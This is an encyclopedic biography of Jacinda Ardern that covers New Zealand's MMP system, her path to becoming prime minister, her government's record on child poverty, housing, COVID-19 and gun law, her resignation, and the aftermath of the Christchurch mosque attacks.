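# Jacinda Ardern: Prime Minister of New Zealand and Christchurch Call Envoy

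## From Labour Party worker to prime minister, 1999–2017

Jacinda Ardern (born 1980) was prime minister of New Zealand from October 2017 to January 2023. After a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, she co-founded the Christchurch Call, a set of non-binding commitments by governments and online companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Her career matters to technology governance mainly because the Call is an early test of how far a head of government can get technology companies to act by agreement.

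### The voting system

New Zealand elects its parliament by mixed-member proportional representation (MMP). Voters chose the system in a 1993 referendum with 53.9 per cent support, according to *The 1992 referendum* in Te Ara, the national encyclopedia. They first used it in 1996.

Each voter has two votes. One goes to a candidate in the local electorate (constituency), and the candidate with the most votes becomes an electorate MP. The other goes to a party, and this party vote largely decides how many of the 120 seats each party holds. A party gets no seats unless it wins 5 per cent of the party vote or at least one electorate, as the Electoral Commission's *What is MMP?* explains. When a party's share of the party vote entitles it to more seats than it has won locally, it fills the rest with list MPs, who come from a list of candidates that the party ranked before the election.

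Labour's 2017 result shows how this works. In the official count, reported in the Electoral Commission's *2017 General Election*, Labour won 36.9 per cent of the party vote. Just under 5 per cent of votes went to parties that did not qualify for seats, so Labour had about 38.7 per cent of the votes that counted, which gave it 46 seats. It had won 29 electorates, and 17 people from its list filled the rest. If it had lost five of those electorates to National, its main rival, it would still have had 46 seats, with 22 from the list.

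A single party rarely wins a majority under this system, so parties usually negotiate after the election to form a government. Two or more parties can form a coalition and share the ministries. A smaller party can also stay outside the coalition and promise confidence and supply, meaning it backs the government on budgets and confidence votes but can vote as it chooses on many other matters.

### Training for office

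Ardern joined the Labour Party at 17. Her aunt Marie, a longstanding member, recruited her to help re-elect New Plymouth MP Harry Duynhoven in the 1999 campaign. She completed a three-year communications degree in politics and public relations at the University of Waikato in 2001. She then worked as a researcher for Phil Goff, a senior Labour politician, and later for Helen Clark, the prime minister. According to the Aotearoa New Zealand Review of Books' review of her memoir, *A Different Kind of Power*, hours of door-knocking for the Mormon church had prepared her for party work.

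In 2006 she moved to London and became a senior policy adviser in the Cabinet Office under Tony Blair. She was one of about 80 people in a policy unit and did not meet Blair there, though profiles tend to emphasise the connection. She also spent time at the Home Office, the interior ministry, helping with a review of policing in England and Wales. A Labour campaign organiser writing in the New Statesman (2017) noted that her speeches often mentioned a student job in a fish-and-chip shop but not the London job, though the London job was presumably more formative.

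In January 2008 the International Union of Socialist Youth, a worldwide federation of left-wing youth organisations, elected Ardern president for two years. She was the second woman to hold the post, according to The National, an Emirati newspaper. She was 27 and had worked in government in two countries, but had never stood for parliament.

### A list MP, 2008–2017

Labour ranked her 20th on its list for the 2008 election, a very high place for someone who was not yet an MP, and one that almost guaranteed her a seat. She came home to campaign and also stood in Waikato, a safe National electorate, where she lost. She entered parliament through the list as its youngest member, just as Labour lost power after nine years.

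Ardern again lost her electorate race in the next two elections but returned to parliament through the party list. National's Nikki Kaye beat her in Auckland Central by 717 votes in 2011 and by 600 in 2014, while her list place rose from 13th to fifth. Either defeat would have put her out of parliament under a purely local system, but under MMP her standing in the party kept her in. That standing kept rising. Goff, as leader, made her spokesperson for youth affairs. His successor, David Shearer, gave her social development and ranked her fourth in the party's team. Andrew Little, leader from 2014, gave her justice, children, small business, and arts and culture. She held all these roles in opposition, so she had never run a ministry when she became prime minister.

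Shearer resigned in December 2016 as MP for Mount Albert, a winnable Auckland electorate. Only Ardern sought the Labour nomination, and she took 77 per cent of the preliminary count in the by-election on 25 February 2017. Within days Annette King, Little's deputy, announced her retirement, and Labour's MPs unanimously chose Ardern to replace her. Reporters were already asking whether Ardern would replace Little too. "I've never seen anybody as a threat," he said in Newshub's *Jacinda Ardern's no threat to me* (2017).

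### Seven weeks before the election

Labour's support then fell from 30 per cent in early June to 27 in July and a record low of 24 at the end of that month in the Colmar Brunton poll for the broadcaster TVNZ, the NZ Herald reported. Part of the last drop was largely unrelated to Little. On 16 July the Green Party's co-leader, Metiria Turei, admitted to past benefit fraud to show how inadequate welfare payments were, and left-leaning voters moved from Labour to the Greens. The political scientist Jack Vowles, in *Populism and the 2017 Election*, treats this as the event that upset a contest most people expected National to win again.

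On 26 July Little told Ardern that he did not think he could turn things around and that she should take over. She refused and told him to "stick it out". She later told a school audience, Newstalk ZB reported, that the question came up every day until 1 August and that she said no each time. She did not list her reasons, but some of them were probably that the election was less than two months away, that a fifth leader in six years would look like panic, and that she would have had to answer for a heavy defeat. On 31 July she was still publicly promising to work alongside Little until the election.

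Little resigned the next morning. Labour's private polling had the party at 23 per cent, and he said the daily story about the polls had drowned out everything else, according to *Little walks the plank* (2017), a report by the public radio broadcaster RNZ. Ardern said she learned of his decision in a taxi on the way to parliament. The account of her as a reluctant successor rests largely on her own word, and a deputy who was plotting would also have professed loyalty. Little's conduct is better evidence of her reluctance. He nominated her himself, and three years later he said he had "never had a moment's regret", according to Newshub's *'Never had a moment's regret'* (2020).

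Ardern's colleagues elected her leader unopposed, with Kelvin Davis as deputy. In *Gender, Populism and Jacinda Ardern*, the political scientists Curtin and Greaves think it too simple to call this a "glass cliff", the pattern in which organisations give women the top job once failure is likely. New Zealand parties often drop an opposition leader who polls below 30 per cent, Labour had already replaced three men that way, and Ardern was outpolling Little as preferred prime minister. Expectations were low. Mike Williams, a former Labour president, called her promotion a gamble that he would take, and told the business paper NBR that success meant "anything better than 23%".

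Ardern promised a campaign of "relentless positivity". Labour reached 37 per cent in the Colmar Brunton poll by mid-August and 43 per cent by the end of the month, two points ahead of National. It was the party's first lead in over a decade.

Ardern accounted for less of Labour's first jump in the polls than the headlines implied. Turei resigned on 9 August after further scrutiny of her story, and in the mid-August poll Labour gained 13 points while the Greens lost 10.7 (Curia, *One News Colmar Brunton poll early August 2017*, 2017). Many of the voters who switched from the Greens had left Labour only weeks before. Labour's next six-point gain is harder to attribute to the Greens' losses, because National and New Zealand First also lost support. Labour's two-point lead was well within the margin of error, as about 800 people gave a preference.

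### The same policies, except on tax

Critics immediately said that Labour had changed its leader but not much else. Tarrant and Tibshraeny noted in *Labour's new leader Jacinda Ardern mindful of intergenerational inequality* that her first question in parliament as leader was very similar to one Little would have asked. From the left, Jacobin's *New Zealand's Paper Left* (2017) argued that the contest between young and old hid the lack of any real challenge to the political status quo. Others attributed her popularity to her youth and looks.

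The critics were mostly right about policy, since Ardern inherited a platform seven weeks before the election and kept nearly all of it. But the polls moved while the policies barely changed, which suggests that voters were responding to Ardern herself. Results from the New Zealand Election Study, which surveyed a random sample of people on the electoral rolls, are consistent with this. Respondents rated National's leader, Bill English, as more competent than Ardern, but rated her as more trustworthy by a somewhat larger margin.

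The exception was tax, which got her into trouble. Labour had campaigned for a capital gains tax in 2011 and 2014 and lost votes over it both times, even though the plan spared the family home. Little dropped it. He proposed a working group on the whole tax system and promised to put its recommendations to voters at the 2020 election before acting on them. On 22 August Ardern withdrew that promise. She said that if the group told her what would tackle the housing crisis and inequality, sitting on the advice for a year or two "didn't feel right to me".

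There was a case for her position, since house prices were a central complaint of the campaign and a government that believes it has found a remedy has some reason to use it. But she was asking people to vote for a tax whose rate and scope nobody could yet describe, so National could describe it as it liked. It turned Labour's slogan, "let's do this", into "let's tax this". Its finance minister, Steven Joyce, also alleged an $11.7 billion hole in Labour's budget plans, a claim the business journalist Pattrick Smellie called over-reaching in *Labour reverses Ardern's 'captain's call' on tax reform*.

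On 14 September, nine days before the election, Labour retreated on tax. It said it might still pass tax changes in its first term, but none would take effect until 2021, so voters could reject them first. In RNZ's *Labour changes tax strategy after National attacks* (2017), Ardern denied that this was a backdown or a response to polls. Her denial is hard to believe, because one poll that week had Labour 9.5 points behind and party insiders were admitting that the momentum had stalled. English called the change "not much of a walkback" and fairly asked why Labour would not seek a mandate for the tax now. Labour was reluctant because it had already tried that twice.

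### Who could reach 61 seats

National came first in the election of 23 September, with 44.4 per cent of the party vote to Labour's 36.9. Labour gained almost 12 points on its 2014 share, much of it from other opponents of the government. Vowles estimates that about half of Labour's 2017 voters had also voted Labour in 2014, while roughly one in seven had voted Green, one in eight had not voted and one in nine had voted National. These proportions are approximate because they come from a large online sample that was not random.

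In the final count, National won 56 of the 120 seats, short of the 61 needed for a majority. Labour won 46, New Zealand First 9, the Greens 8 and ACT, a small free-market party, 1.

| Combination | Seats | Against the 61 needed |
|---|---|---|
| National + ACT | 57 | 4 short |
| Labour + Greens | 54 | 7 short |
| Labour + New Zealand First | 55 | 6 short |
| National + New Zealand First | 65 | 4 to spare |
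| Labour + New Zealand First + Greens | 63 | 2 to spare |

National and the Greens would have had 64 seats, but the Greens had signed a memorandum of understanding with Labour in opposition. That left the choice to New Zealand First, a populist party under Winston Peters, which had won 7.2 per cent of the vote. On election night National had 58 seats, Labour 45 and the Greens 7. Ardern's option of governing with the Greens and New Zealand First would have had 61 seats, and a single absent or rebellious MP could have deprived it of a majority. Special votes, counted over the following two weeks, moved two seats from National to Labour and the Greens.

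Peters negotiated with both large parties at the same time. National could offer a simpler government with one partner and a bigger majority. It had also won the most votes, and English claimed the "moral authority" to try first. Most observers expected Peters to pick National, as he had in 1996. His own voters probably leaned that way too. Among those who answered the Election Study before the decision, 51 per cent wanted a National-led government and 26 per cent a Labour-led one, though the whole group numbered only 235. On 19 October, 26 days after the election, Peters announced that the choice had been between "a modified status quo" and change, and that his party chose Labour.

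The largest party had never before been shut out of government under MMP. Richard Prebble, a former ACT leader, called the result a "coalition of losers" and the decision of one man. He was wrong about the rules, since the winner under MMP is whoever can assemble a majority, and English accepted the outcome on those terms. Prebble's complaint has more merit as a claim about what voters wanted. Vowles, in *The Unexpected Coalition*, found that 48 per cent of respondents had wanted a National-led government on election day and 42 per cent a Labour-led one. Yet the same respondents placed the new government's parties closer to the median voter, on a left–right scale, than either alternative.

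### The price

Labour signed two agreements on 24 October. The *Coalition Agreement* between the New Zealand Labour Party and New Zealand First gave Peters's party four of the 20 Cabinet seats and made Peters deputy prime minister and foreign minister. The party also secured a regional development fund of $1 billion a year, a minimum wage rising in steps to $20 an hour, a pension age fixed at 65 and an effort to add 1,800 police over three years. Labour dropped its campaign proposal for a levy on commercial water use, aimed mainly at irrigators, but kept its royalty on exported bottled water. The agreement followed Labour's policy on immigration.

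The Greens got ministries outside Cabinet, including climate change and conservation, in return for confidence and supply. The *Confidence & Supply Agreement* between the New Zealand Labour Party and Green Party also committed Labour to a Zero Carbon Act, a $100 million green investment fund and a referendum on cannabis by 2020. Labour promised the Greens it would use its best endeavours to establish an ocean sanctuary around the Kermadec Islands, but this depended on New Zealand First's consent. Labour agreed with New Zealand First to work with Māori and other holders of fishing quota towards a solution that satisfied both coalition parties.

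Ardern took office on 26 October 2017, aged 37, as the world's youngest female head of government. New Zealand First's ministers had to support Cabinet decisions in public unless the party leaders had agreed to disagree, while Green ministers were bound only on their own portfolios. The Cabinet Office's *Labour-New Zealand First Coalition, with Confidence and Supply from the Green Party* (2017) also required ministers to consult all three parties on every bill and confirm their support before seeking approval to introduce it. The three parties together held only two seats more than a majority required, so either of Labour's partners could block a law that National opposed by withholding its votes. New Zealand First stopped the capital gains tax in 2019, according to 1News's *No capital gains tax coming from either Labour or National* (2020).

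## Governing New Zealand and resigning, 2017–2023

### Child poverty

Ardern took the new post of minister for child poverty reduction herself and promised to halve child poverty within ten years. The Child Poverty Reduction Act 2018 requires every government to set targets and report on them, so this is the easiest of her promises to check.

Ardern's government spent heavily on support for families and people on benefits. A 2018 package raised family tax credits and paid parents $60 a week for a new baby. From 2020, main benefits rose each year with wages, which usually grow faster than prices, and the 2021 budget added $32 to $55 a week per adult.

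Stats NZ, the official statistics agency, uses several measures of child poverty. Material hardship covers children whose households go without at least seven of 18 essentials, such as doctor's visits or adequate heating, because of cost. The main income measure covers children whose households have less than half the 2018 median income, adjusted for inflation, after paying for housing.

| Measure | 2017/18 | 2021/22 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Target for 2027/28 |
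|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material hardship | 13.3% | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.3% | 6% |
| Low income after housing costs | 22.8% | 14.6% | 18.2% | 17.8% | 10% |

The 2021/22 figures come from Child Poverty Action Group's *Latest official child poverty statistics* (2026), a campaign group's summary of official data. The targets come from the New Zealand Treasury's *Child Poverty Report* (2025), and the other figures come from its *Progress in the last financial year* (2026).

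Ardern resigned halfway through the 2022/23 survey year. Stats NZ's *No Movement In Child Poverty Rates For Year Ended June 2024* reports no significant change in any measure between that year and the next. Most of the rise in child poverty from its 2022 low had therefore probably happened by June 2023, while Labour still governed. RNZ (2025) reported that inflation was at least part of the cause. The Child Poverty Action Group also blames the National-led government, which took office in November 2023 and went back to tying benefits to prices in April 2024. That change will cost families more each year it lasts, but the latest rise in hardship is within the survey's margin of error.

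Ardern got almost two-thirds of the way to her ten-year target on income in four years, and more than half of that gain has lasted. The gain on hardship was smaller and has since disappeared.

### Housing and the tax she ruled out

KiwiBuild did far worse. Labour had promised 100,000 affordable homes in ten years, most of them to be built by developers. The state bought homes off the plans and resold them, or promised developers that it would buy any that failed to sell, as The Spinoff's *Is KiwiBuild finally on its last legs?* (2024) explains. The guarantee was meant to get developers to start projects they would otherwise have thought too risky.

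The government had promised 1,000 homes by July 2019. By September it had 258, and it dropped its target of 100,000 homes in a decade. The housing minister, Megan Woods, admitted that pursuing the target had led to contracts for homes in places where few first-home buyers were looking, SunLive reported. Four months after Ardern left office, the total was 1,805, according to Kelly (2023), a manager at the state housing agency. That was under 2 per cent of the original target, halfway through the decade. By May 2025 the agency, Kāinga Ora (2025), counted 2,846 finished homes and 879 under construction, and the programme was winding down.

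The rest of Ardern's housing record was stronger than KiwiBuild. The state had 12,017 more public homes in 2023 than in October 2017, according to Public Spectrum's *NZ Gov sets new record with 12,000 additional public homes delivered*. Two new sets of planning rules also forced councils to allow denser building, and the opposition National Party backed the stronger set.

In February 2019, a majority of Ardern's tax working group recommended a broad capital gains tax, but her coalition partner, New Zealand First, opposed it. In April, Ardern dropped the tax and said Labour would not campaign for one again while she led the party. She lacked the votes to pass the tax, but the coalition did not force her to rule it out for the future. She had reason to, because the idea had already hurt Labour at three elections and a fourth was 18 months away. But when Labour won a majority in 2020, she had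 already promised not to use it to introduce the tax. An opinion writer in The Spinoff later mocked her finance minister, Grant Robertson, for calling the tax system "unfair and unbalanced" in his farewell speech after repeatedly rejecting a capital gains tax in office.

The Zero Carbon Act of November 2019 went better, partly because Ardern and the Greens' climate minister, James Shaw, got National to vote for it. It commits New Zealand to net zero emissions by 2050 for every greenhouse gas except methane from livestock and waste. That methane has its own target, a cut of 24 to 47 per cent from 2017 levels by 2050. The scientific case for treating it separately is that methane breaks down in the air much faster than carbon dioxide, and the political case is that farming produces about half the country's emissions. An independent commission advises on a series of emissions budgets. Ardern's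 government never managed to put a price on farm emissions.

Cross-party support helped decide what survived the change of government in 2023.

| Reform | What the National-led government did |
|---|---|
| Child poverty targets | Kept the law and the 2028 goals, but set a hardship target of 11% for 2026/27, looser than the 9% for 2023/24 |
| Benefits linked to wages | Reversed in April 2024 |
| Free school lunches | Kept, at about half the cost per meal |
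| Zero Carbon Act | Kept, but announced a lower methane target of 14 to 24% in 2025 |
| Ban on new offshore oil and gas exploration | Repealed in 2025 |
| Denser housing rules | Agreed to make the stronger set optional for councils |
| Fair pay agreements (minimum terms across an industry) | Repealed in December 2023 |

### Choosing elimination

On 19 March 2020 Ardern closed the border to almost everyone except citizens and residents. Two days later she introduced four alert levels, from level 1 (prepare) to level 4 (stay at home except for essential work, food and exercise). On 23 March, when New Zealand had 102 known COVID-19 cases and no deaths, she announced that level 4 would begin in two days. *Two years since NZ first locked down* (Science Media Centre, 2022) treats that speech as the start of the elimination approach.

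The usual alternative to elimination was mitigation, which meant letting the virus spread but slowing it enough for hospitals to cope. Existing pandemic plans mostly assumed this approach. Mitigation would have cost less at first, and in March 2020 nobody could be sure that elimination was possible. But New Zealand had no land border, few enough cases to trace, and hospitals that were short of staff and capacity. The country could still fall back on mitigation if elimination failed, but it would be very hard to switch to elimination after letting the virus spread.

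The first lockdown lasted seven weeks and worked; the country then went 102 days without a community case, until 11 August 2020, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *What happened*. People went to work, school and rugby matches while much of the world could not. The High Court later held that the stay-at-home order was justified but lacked a legal basis for its first nine days.

Ardern led Labour to victory on 17 October 2020 with 50 per cent of the party vote and 65 of the 120 seats, the first single-party majority under MMP. Labour came first on the party vote in 71 of 72 electorates. National had had three leaders that year, and New Zealand First lost all its seats. The Election Study suggests that about 16 per cent of 2020 voters had moved from National to Labour since 2017, and that these voters overwhelmingly liked Ardern personally. They had not necessarily been converted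 to Labour's policies, so their votes would be easy to lose.

### The quarantine lottery

Elimination depended on controlling the border. From 9 April 2020, almost everyone who arrived spent 14 days under guard in a hotel or similar facility (Jack and Corich, *Rapid Assessment of MIQ*). About 230,000 arrivals went through the system in just over two years, and it stopped more than 4,600 cases, according to Newshub's *COVID-19 MIQ worker looks back at past 2.5 years as last facility* (2022). That is roughly one arrival in 50, and any of these cases could have started an outbreak that led to another lockdown.

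There were never enough managed isolation rooms. Around 80,000 New Zealanders were temporarily overseas when the pandemic began, and 800,000 more lived abroad. From September 2021, people who wanted a room entered an online lobby that gave them a random place in the queue. People missed funerals and the deaths of parents, while places went to athletes and performers. The Spinoff's *Covid-19 Royal Commission releases first report* (2024) reports that people commonly called the booking system a "cruel lottery".

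In April 2022 the High Court ruled on a challenge by Grounded Kiwis, a group of New Zealanders stuck abroad. It accepted that the state could require quarantine and limit the number of places. But it found that in late 2021 the lottery for places, which had only narrow exceptions for emergencies, took too little account of individual need and unjustifiably limited some citizens' right to enter their own country. This seems right, because allocating places by need would have let in no more infected people than allocating them at random.

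### Delta and the end of elimination

On 17 August 2021 the government put the whole country back into level 4 lockdown after a single community case of the more infectious Delta variant. Only about a fifth of the population had received two vaccine doses, so letting Delta spread would have been very dangerous. Most of the country was out of lockdown in three weeks, but Auckland, the largest city, stayed under tight restrictions for 107 days.

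The lockdown did not eliminate Delta in Auckland. On 4 October Ardern signalled a change, saying the country would control the virus as best it could while it vaccinated people. She did not say plainly that elimination was over or what had replaced it. According to The Spinoff, the royal commission that her government set up in December 2022 heard that decision-makers were reluctant to announce the end of elimination because they feared the public reaction. The lack of a clear announcement made it harder for Aucklanders to know why they were still locked down. In December a "traffic light" system of milder restrictions replaced the alert levels.

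The case for keeping Auckland closed after October rested mainly on vaccination. Māori and Pacific people were younger on average, had received vaccines later and were at greater risk of severe illness, so each extra week protected many of them. The commission accepted that ministers had made this judgement, but noted that Victoria and New South Wales had ended lockdowns at lower vaccination levels without any associated rise in cases. It thought a faster vaccine rollout in Māori and Pacific communities would probably have shortened the lockdown. Māori and Pacific health providers had proposed drive-through and family clinics early on, but officials preferred fixed sites.

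### How many lives

COVID-19 had caused or contributed to an estimated 5,500 deaths in New Zealand by January 2024. Estimates of how many more people would have died under another policy vary widely because they compare New Zealand's response with different alternatives.

The highest common figure for lives saved, 80,000, comes from March 2020 modelling of how many people would die if nobody tried to stop the virus, about 1.6 per cent of the population. It was a reasonable warning at the time but is a poor estimate of lives saved, because any government would have done something and people would have stayed at home anyway once hospitals filled up.

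Ardern has since put the number of lives saved at about 24,000. Comparing New Zealand with badly hit countries that did take measures gives a roughly similar number. At the official death rate of the United States, New Zealand would have had about 18,000 deaths. The Public Health Communication Centre, a research group at the University of Otago, recommends this kind of comparison, with the path that most countries took. The result still depends on which countries are chosen and on whether one counts recorded COVID-19 deaths or all deaths above the normal level. A separate estimate of 6,500 lives saved covers only vaccination, so it is not comparable with the other two.

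Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues report in *Covid-19 Inquiry* that New Zealand's excess mortality during the pandemic was among the lowest of any country. Michael Baker has a stake in that verdict because he was an early advocate of eliminating the virus, but the inquiry's commissioners, who had no such stake, came to much the same view.

### What the royal commission found

The Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned reported in two phases. *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2024), the report from the first phase, covered the whole response and set out six lessons, beginning with managing pandemics "to look after all aspects of people's lives". The commission judged elimination and the lockdowns effective. Its main criticism was that officials and ministers had wasted the quiet year before Delta. They were busy with daily problems and had no plan for what to do if elimination stopped working.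 Chris Hipkins, who had been the COVID-19 minister, agreed that everyone had been focused on "right now".

New Zealand First and ACT, both now in government with National, wanted a second phase of the COVID-19 inquiry, with new commissioners, to examine vaccines, mandates, lockdowns and testing from February 2021 to October 2022. Hipkins complained that these dates left out the period when New Zealand First had been in Ardern's cabinet, and that the aim was to give conspiracy theorists a platform. In its second *Whītiki Aotearoa* report (2026), the Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned concluded that the country "did well" and that decisions were mostly "considered and appropriate", but that the government had adapted too slowly to later variants. It said its lessons did not detract from the overall success of the response.

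Its specific criticisms were sharper. Gabel (2026), in *Ardern responds to criticism from Royal Commission's final report into Covid response*, lists several:

- Ministers kept Auckland locked down for four days longer than the director-general of health recommended, to allow more testing.
- The health ministry recommended ending the vaccine mandate for health workers on 29 August 2022, and ministers ended it on 26 September.
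- Slow approval of rapid tests left people without a reliable way to find out whether they were infected once Omicron, a still more infectious variant, overwhelmed the laboratories in early 2022.

In its summary on Beehive (2026), its official website, the government stressed the first point. But four days is a small part of 107, and the commission also found that lockdown decisions closely followed public health advice. The stronger criticism is that officials should have been preparing a different strategy in the months before and had not started.

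An expert group had advised against requiring two vaccine doses for 12- to 17-year-olds because of a risk of heart inflammation, but the mandate stayed. Gabel reports that the commission found this advice never reached ministers, but the government maintained that they had been told. Which account is right greatly affects how blame is divided between ministers and the ministry.

Pandemic spending is a weaker part of the government's record. The Treasury put the total cost of the pandemic at $66 billion. About half of the $60 billion response and recovery fund went to things unrelated to the pandemic, according to RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026). The commission wanted public debt reduced before the next shock.

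Ardern and Robertson accepted both reports. "We got a lot right. More than most," they said, but they conceded that some areas could have been better. They had given evidence in private and refused to appear at public hearings, which was a pity because the inquiry was so concerned with trust. Lynch (2026) reported in *Government response to Covid19 investigation* that in July 2026 the government accepted all 63 recommendations in some form, but only 21 in full.

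### Losing the room

Labour's support fell through 2022, and by the end of the year the party trailed National. Annual inflation had reached 7.3 per cent by mid-year. Open borders and the spread of Omicron had also ended the bargain of 2020, when people accepted tight rules in return for an almost normal life. "We lost the room in Auckland," Hipkins later said, according to Shepparton News. These causes are hard to separate because prices rose as patience with the restrictions ran out, and governments in many other countries were also losing support over inflation.

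Ardern's support held up better than her party's. In August 2022 she had her worst result yet as preferred prime minister in the 1News poll, but still led National's Christopher Luxon by 30 per cent to 22 per cent.

A minority had come to hate Ardern. In February and March 2022, about 3,000 people occupied the grounds of parliament to protest vaccine mandates. Some hung nooses and called for politicians to be executed. The occupation lasted 23 days and ended in a violent clash with police.

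Police recorded 18 threats against Ardern in 2019, 32 in 2020 and 50 in 2021, according to figures they released under the Official Information Act. They could not establish a motive in every case, but opposition to vaccination motivated some of the threats, and anger at the gun law passed after the mosque attacks motivated others. The figures cover only threats police knew about, so some of the increase may reflect better reporting. They also leave out most online abuse. An NZ Herald investigation found rape and death threats online, and Kate Hannah, who directed the Disinformation Project, a research group, said such abuse was prolific on mainstream platforms, particularly Facebook.

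### The resignation

On 19 January 2023 Ardern announced that she would step down within three weeks. She said that she no longer had "enough in the tank" and that she had hoped over the summer to find the energy for another term but had not. She added that there was no other reason. Chris Hipkins replaced her as prime minister on 25 January.

Most coverage attributed Ardern's resignation to burnout, which she denied in 2025, the year her memoir came out. Her denial is compatible with her 2023 explanation if she meant that she could have carried on but not well enough, which is close to what she said in 2023. But both statements are her own account, and politicians rarely give an unflattering reason for leaving.

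Others explained her resignation differently. The journalist Henry Cooke argued in the Guardian that the main reason was the difficulty of winning the October election. Helen Clark, the former prime minister for whom Ardern had once worked, pointed to a level of hatred she had never seen in New Zealand politics. Debbie Ngarewa-Packer, co-leader of the Māori Party, said that vilification had driven Ardern from office. Ardern denied this. Brigitte Morten, a former adviser to National ministers, called Clark's remarks condescending and said nobody would make them about a man. Luxon preferred to talk about the government's record, particularly on the economy.

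The dates are consistent with all of these explanations. Before Ardern resigned, Labour was behind in the polls, the threats had multiplied and KiwiBuild had fallen far short of its original target. None of this shows how much each factor influenced her decision. One difficulty with Cooke's explanation, which he half-acknowledged, is that Ardern was still more popular than her opponent and was probably Labour's best hope of winning. A leader thinking only of the party's chances might well have stayed, but one who was worn down or did not want to end on a defeat might have gone.

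What happened next does not settle the question either. Hipkins dropped several unpopular policies and Labour briefly moved ahead of National in the polls, which suggests that changing leader did the party no immediate harm. But in October 2023 Labour won 26.9 per cent of the vote, just over half its share three years earlier, and lost office.

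## The Christchurch attacks and the Christchurch Call, 2019–2023

On 15 March 2019, almost 17 months into Ardern's first term, a gunman killed 51 people at the Al Noor Mosque and the Linwood Islamic Centre in Christchurch. He streamed the first 17 minutes live on Facebook, according to HSToday, a US security news site. He later pleaded guilty and is serving life in prison without parole.

Ardern called the mosque shootings a terrorist attack that afternoon and said of the victims, many of them migrants or refugees, "they are us". She flew to Christchurch the next day, wore a headscarf to meet the Muslim community, and later told parliament that she would never say the killer's name. RNZ's *Facebook removed 1.5mill videos of mosques attacks* (2019) reported that, two days after the attack, she said she would look to discuss livestreaming directly with Facebook. Six days after the attack, she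 announced a gun ban.

### The gun law

A standard firearms licence had covered semi-automatic guns limited to seven shots, according to the World Economic Forum's *New Zealand's parliament has voted 119-1 to change its gun laws* (2019). Military-style weapons needed a special endorsement. But licence holders could easily buy larger magazines separately, as the attacker had.

On 21 March the government reclassified many semi-automatics as military-style, so a standard licence no longer covered them. It introduced a bill on 1 April, and parliament passed it 119 to 1 on 10 April. The law took effect on 12 April, four weeks after the attack. It banned most semi-automatic firearms, the parts and magazines that could be used to make them, and pump-action shotguns holding more than five shots, according to 1News' *Parliament overwhelmingly votes for tougher new gun laws* (2019). Guns of .22 calibre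 or less holding up to ten rounds stayed legal, and dealers, pest controllers and collectors got narrow exemptions, according to MPR News' *New Zealand passes law banning most semi-automatic weapons* (2019).

David Seymour, the leader of ACT, cast the only vote against and reasonably asked why parliament was rushing. The Firearms Safety Authority's *2019 firearms law changes* records that over 13,000 people and groups made submissions to a committee stage shortened to days. The order of 21 March had already dealt with most of the risk of stockpiling, which is the usual reason for hurrying a gun ban. Ardern could probably have given the committee another month with little added risk to public safety, though she might have lost some of the near-unanimous support.

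Owners had until 20 December to hand in banned guns for compensation. By February 2020, police and gunsmiths had collected or modified 61,332 firearms, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Auditor-General's overview*. Police estimated that between 55,000 and 240,000 banned guns were in circulation, so the buyback may have caught anywhere from a quarter of them to nearly all. The Council of Licensed Firearms Owners used the higher estimate and called the scheme an abject failure, in Scoop's *A-G Report Says No Evidence To Back Up Safety Claims*. The Auditor-General said he could not determine whether the scheme was value for money. Police expected to pay about $120 million in compensation and spend up to $35 million on administration, nearly double the amount budgeted for it.

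Police had records of the military-style guns that had always needed an endorsement. There were at most 15,037 of these, of which owners had handed in 10,009, police were processing another 4,211, and 817 remained to be traced. People whose guns were on record mostly complied, but little can be inferred from this about owners whose guns were not. These figures are a good argument for the firearms registry that parliament approved in 2020 and police opened in June 2023.

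The ban stayed in place after the change of government. National had agreed with ACT to rewrite the arms law, and gave the job to Nicole McKee, an ACT minister. In the New Zealand Government's *Licenced firearm owners heard with improvements to Arms Bill* (2026), McKee said the changes of 2019 and 2020 had treated licensed owners "as villains" while failing to reduce crime by the unlicensed. The second criticism is partly unfair, since Ardern aimed the ban at massacres by people who could buy guns legally, as the Christchurch attacker had. McKee proposed letting some people use semi-automatics under strict range conditions, but cabinet refused, according to RNZ's *'So relieved'* (2025).

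Most of the Arms Act 2026 has been in force since 23 September. It bars gang members from holding licences and replaces the police unit that ran the system with an independent regulator (Ministry of Justice, *Parliament passes new firearms laws*). It keeps universal registration and the ban on military-style semi-automatics, according to RACS, the surgeons' college, which had lobbied for both. The party that cast the only vote against Ardern's ban has now had charge of the arms law and failed to loosen it, so the ban looks fairly secure.

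### What the state had missed

The attacker held a valid firearms licence. The royal commission that Ardern set up found that police had failed to meet required standards in granting it, according to *Information Sheet 1* (2021), a summary by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Police lacked complete guidance on applicants who had no close relative staff could interview in person, and they had not trained licensing staff systematically. They also did not adequately check whether his referees, a gaming friend and the friend's parent, knew him well enough.

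The commission also criticised the intelligence agencies for concentrating almost entirely on Islamist terrorism until May 2018 without having assessed other threats, but concluded that this was not why they missed the gunman. The only information that could have alerted any agency was an email he sent to parliament's staff just before the attack. When the report came out in December 2020, Ardern apologised for both failings but noted that the commission had not blamed either for the agencies' failure to prevent the shootings, according to The Business Standard's *Christchurch massacre*.

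The royal commission's finding that there was nothing to notice is now disputed. In *He Told Us*, Chris Wilson and Michal Dziwulski trace the attacker's social media posts before the shootings. Rogers (2026) argues in *Are Royal Commissions of Inquiry fit for purpose?* that the book undermines the commission, which took the attacker's own account of his posting at face value and asked what information agencies held instead of what they should have known. The criticism of the commission's methods is persuasive, but it does not show that an agency would have identified him in time, because warnings in his posts are far easier to find now that people know what he did.

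Ardern's government agreed in principle to all 44 of the commission's recommendations. When the National-led government closed the response in August 2024, it counted 22 as implemented, moved 14 into agencies' ordinary work and dropped eight, according to DPMC's *March 15 Royal Commission of Inquiry Recommendations Implementation Status* (2024). "Implemented" means agencies did what ministers asked, which was sometimes less than the commission had wanted.

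The eight recommendations the government dropped included a new national intelligence agency, a single place for the public to report worrying behaviour, and a criminal offence of stirring up racial or religious hatred. Kāpuia, the group advising ministers on the response, objected to dropping the first two, according to a DPMC cabinet paper (2024). Chris Hipkins, by then leader of the opposition, accused the government of shirking, in RNZ's *Government won't progress remaining 8 recommendations of Christchurch terror attack commission* (2024). He was in a weak position to criticise it over hate speech because, as prime minister, he had withdrawn Labour's own bill on the subject in February 2023.

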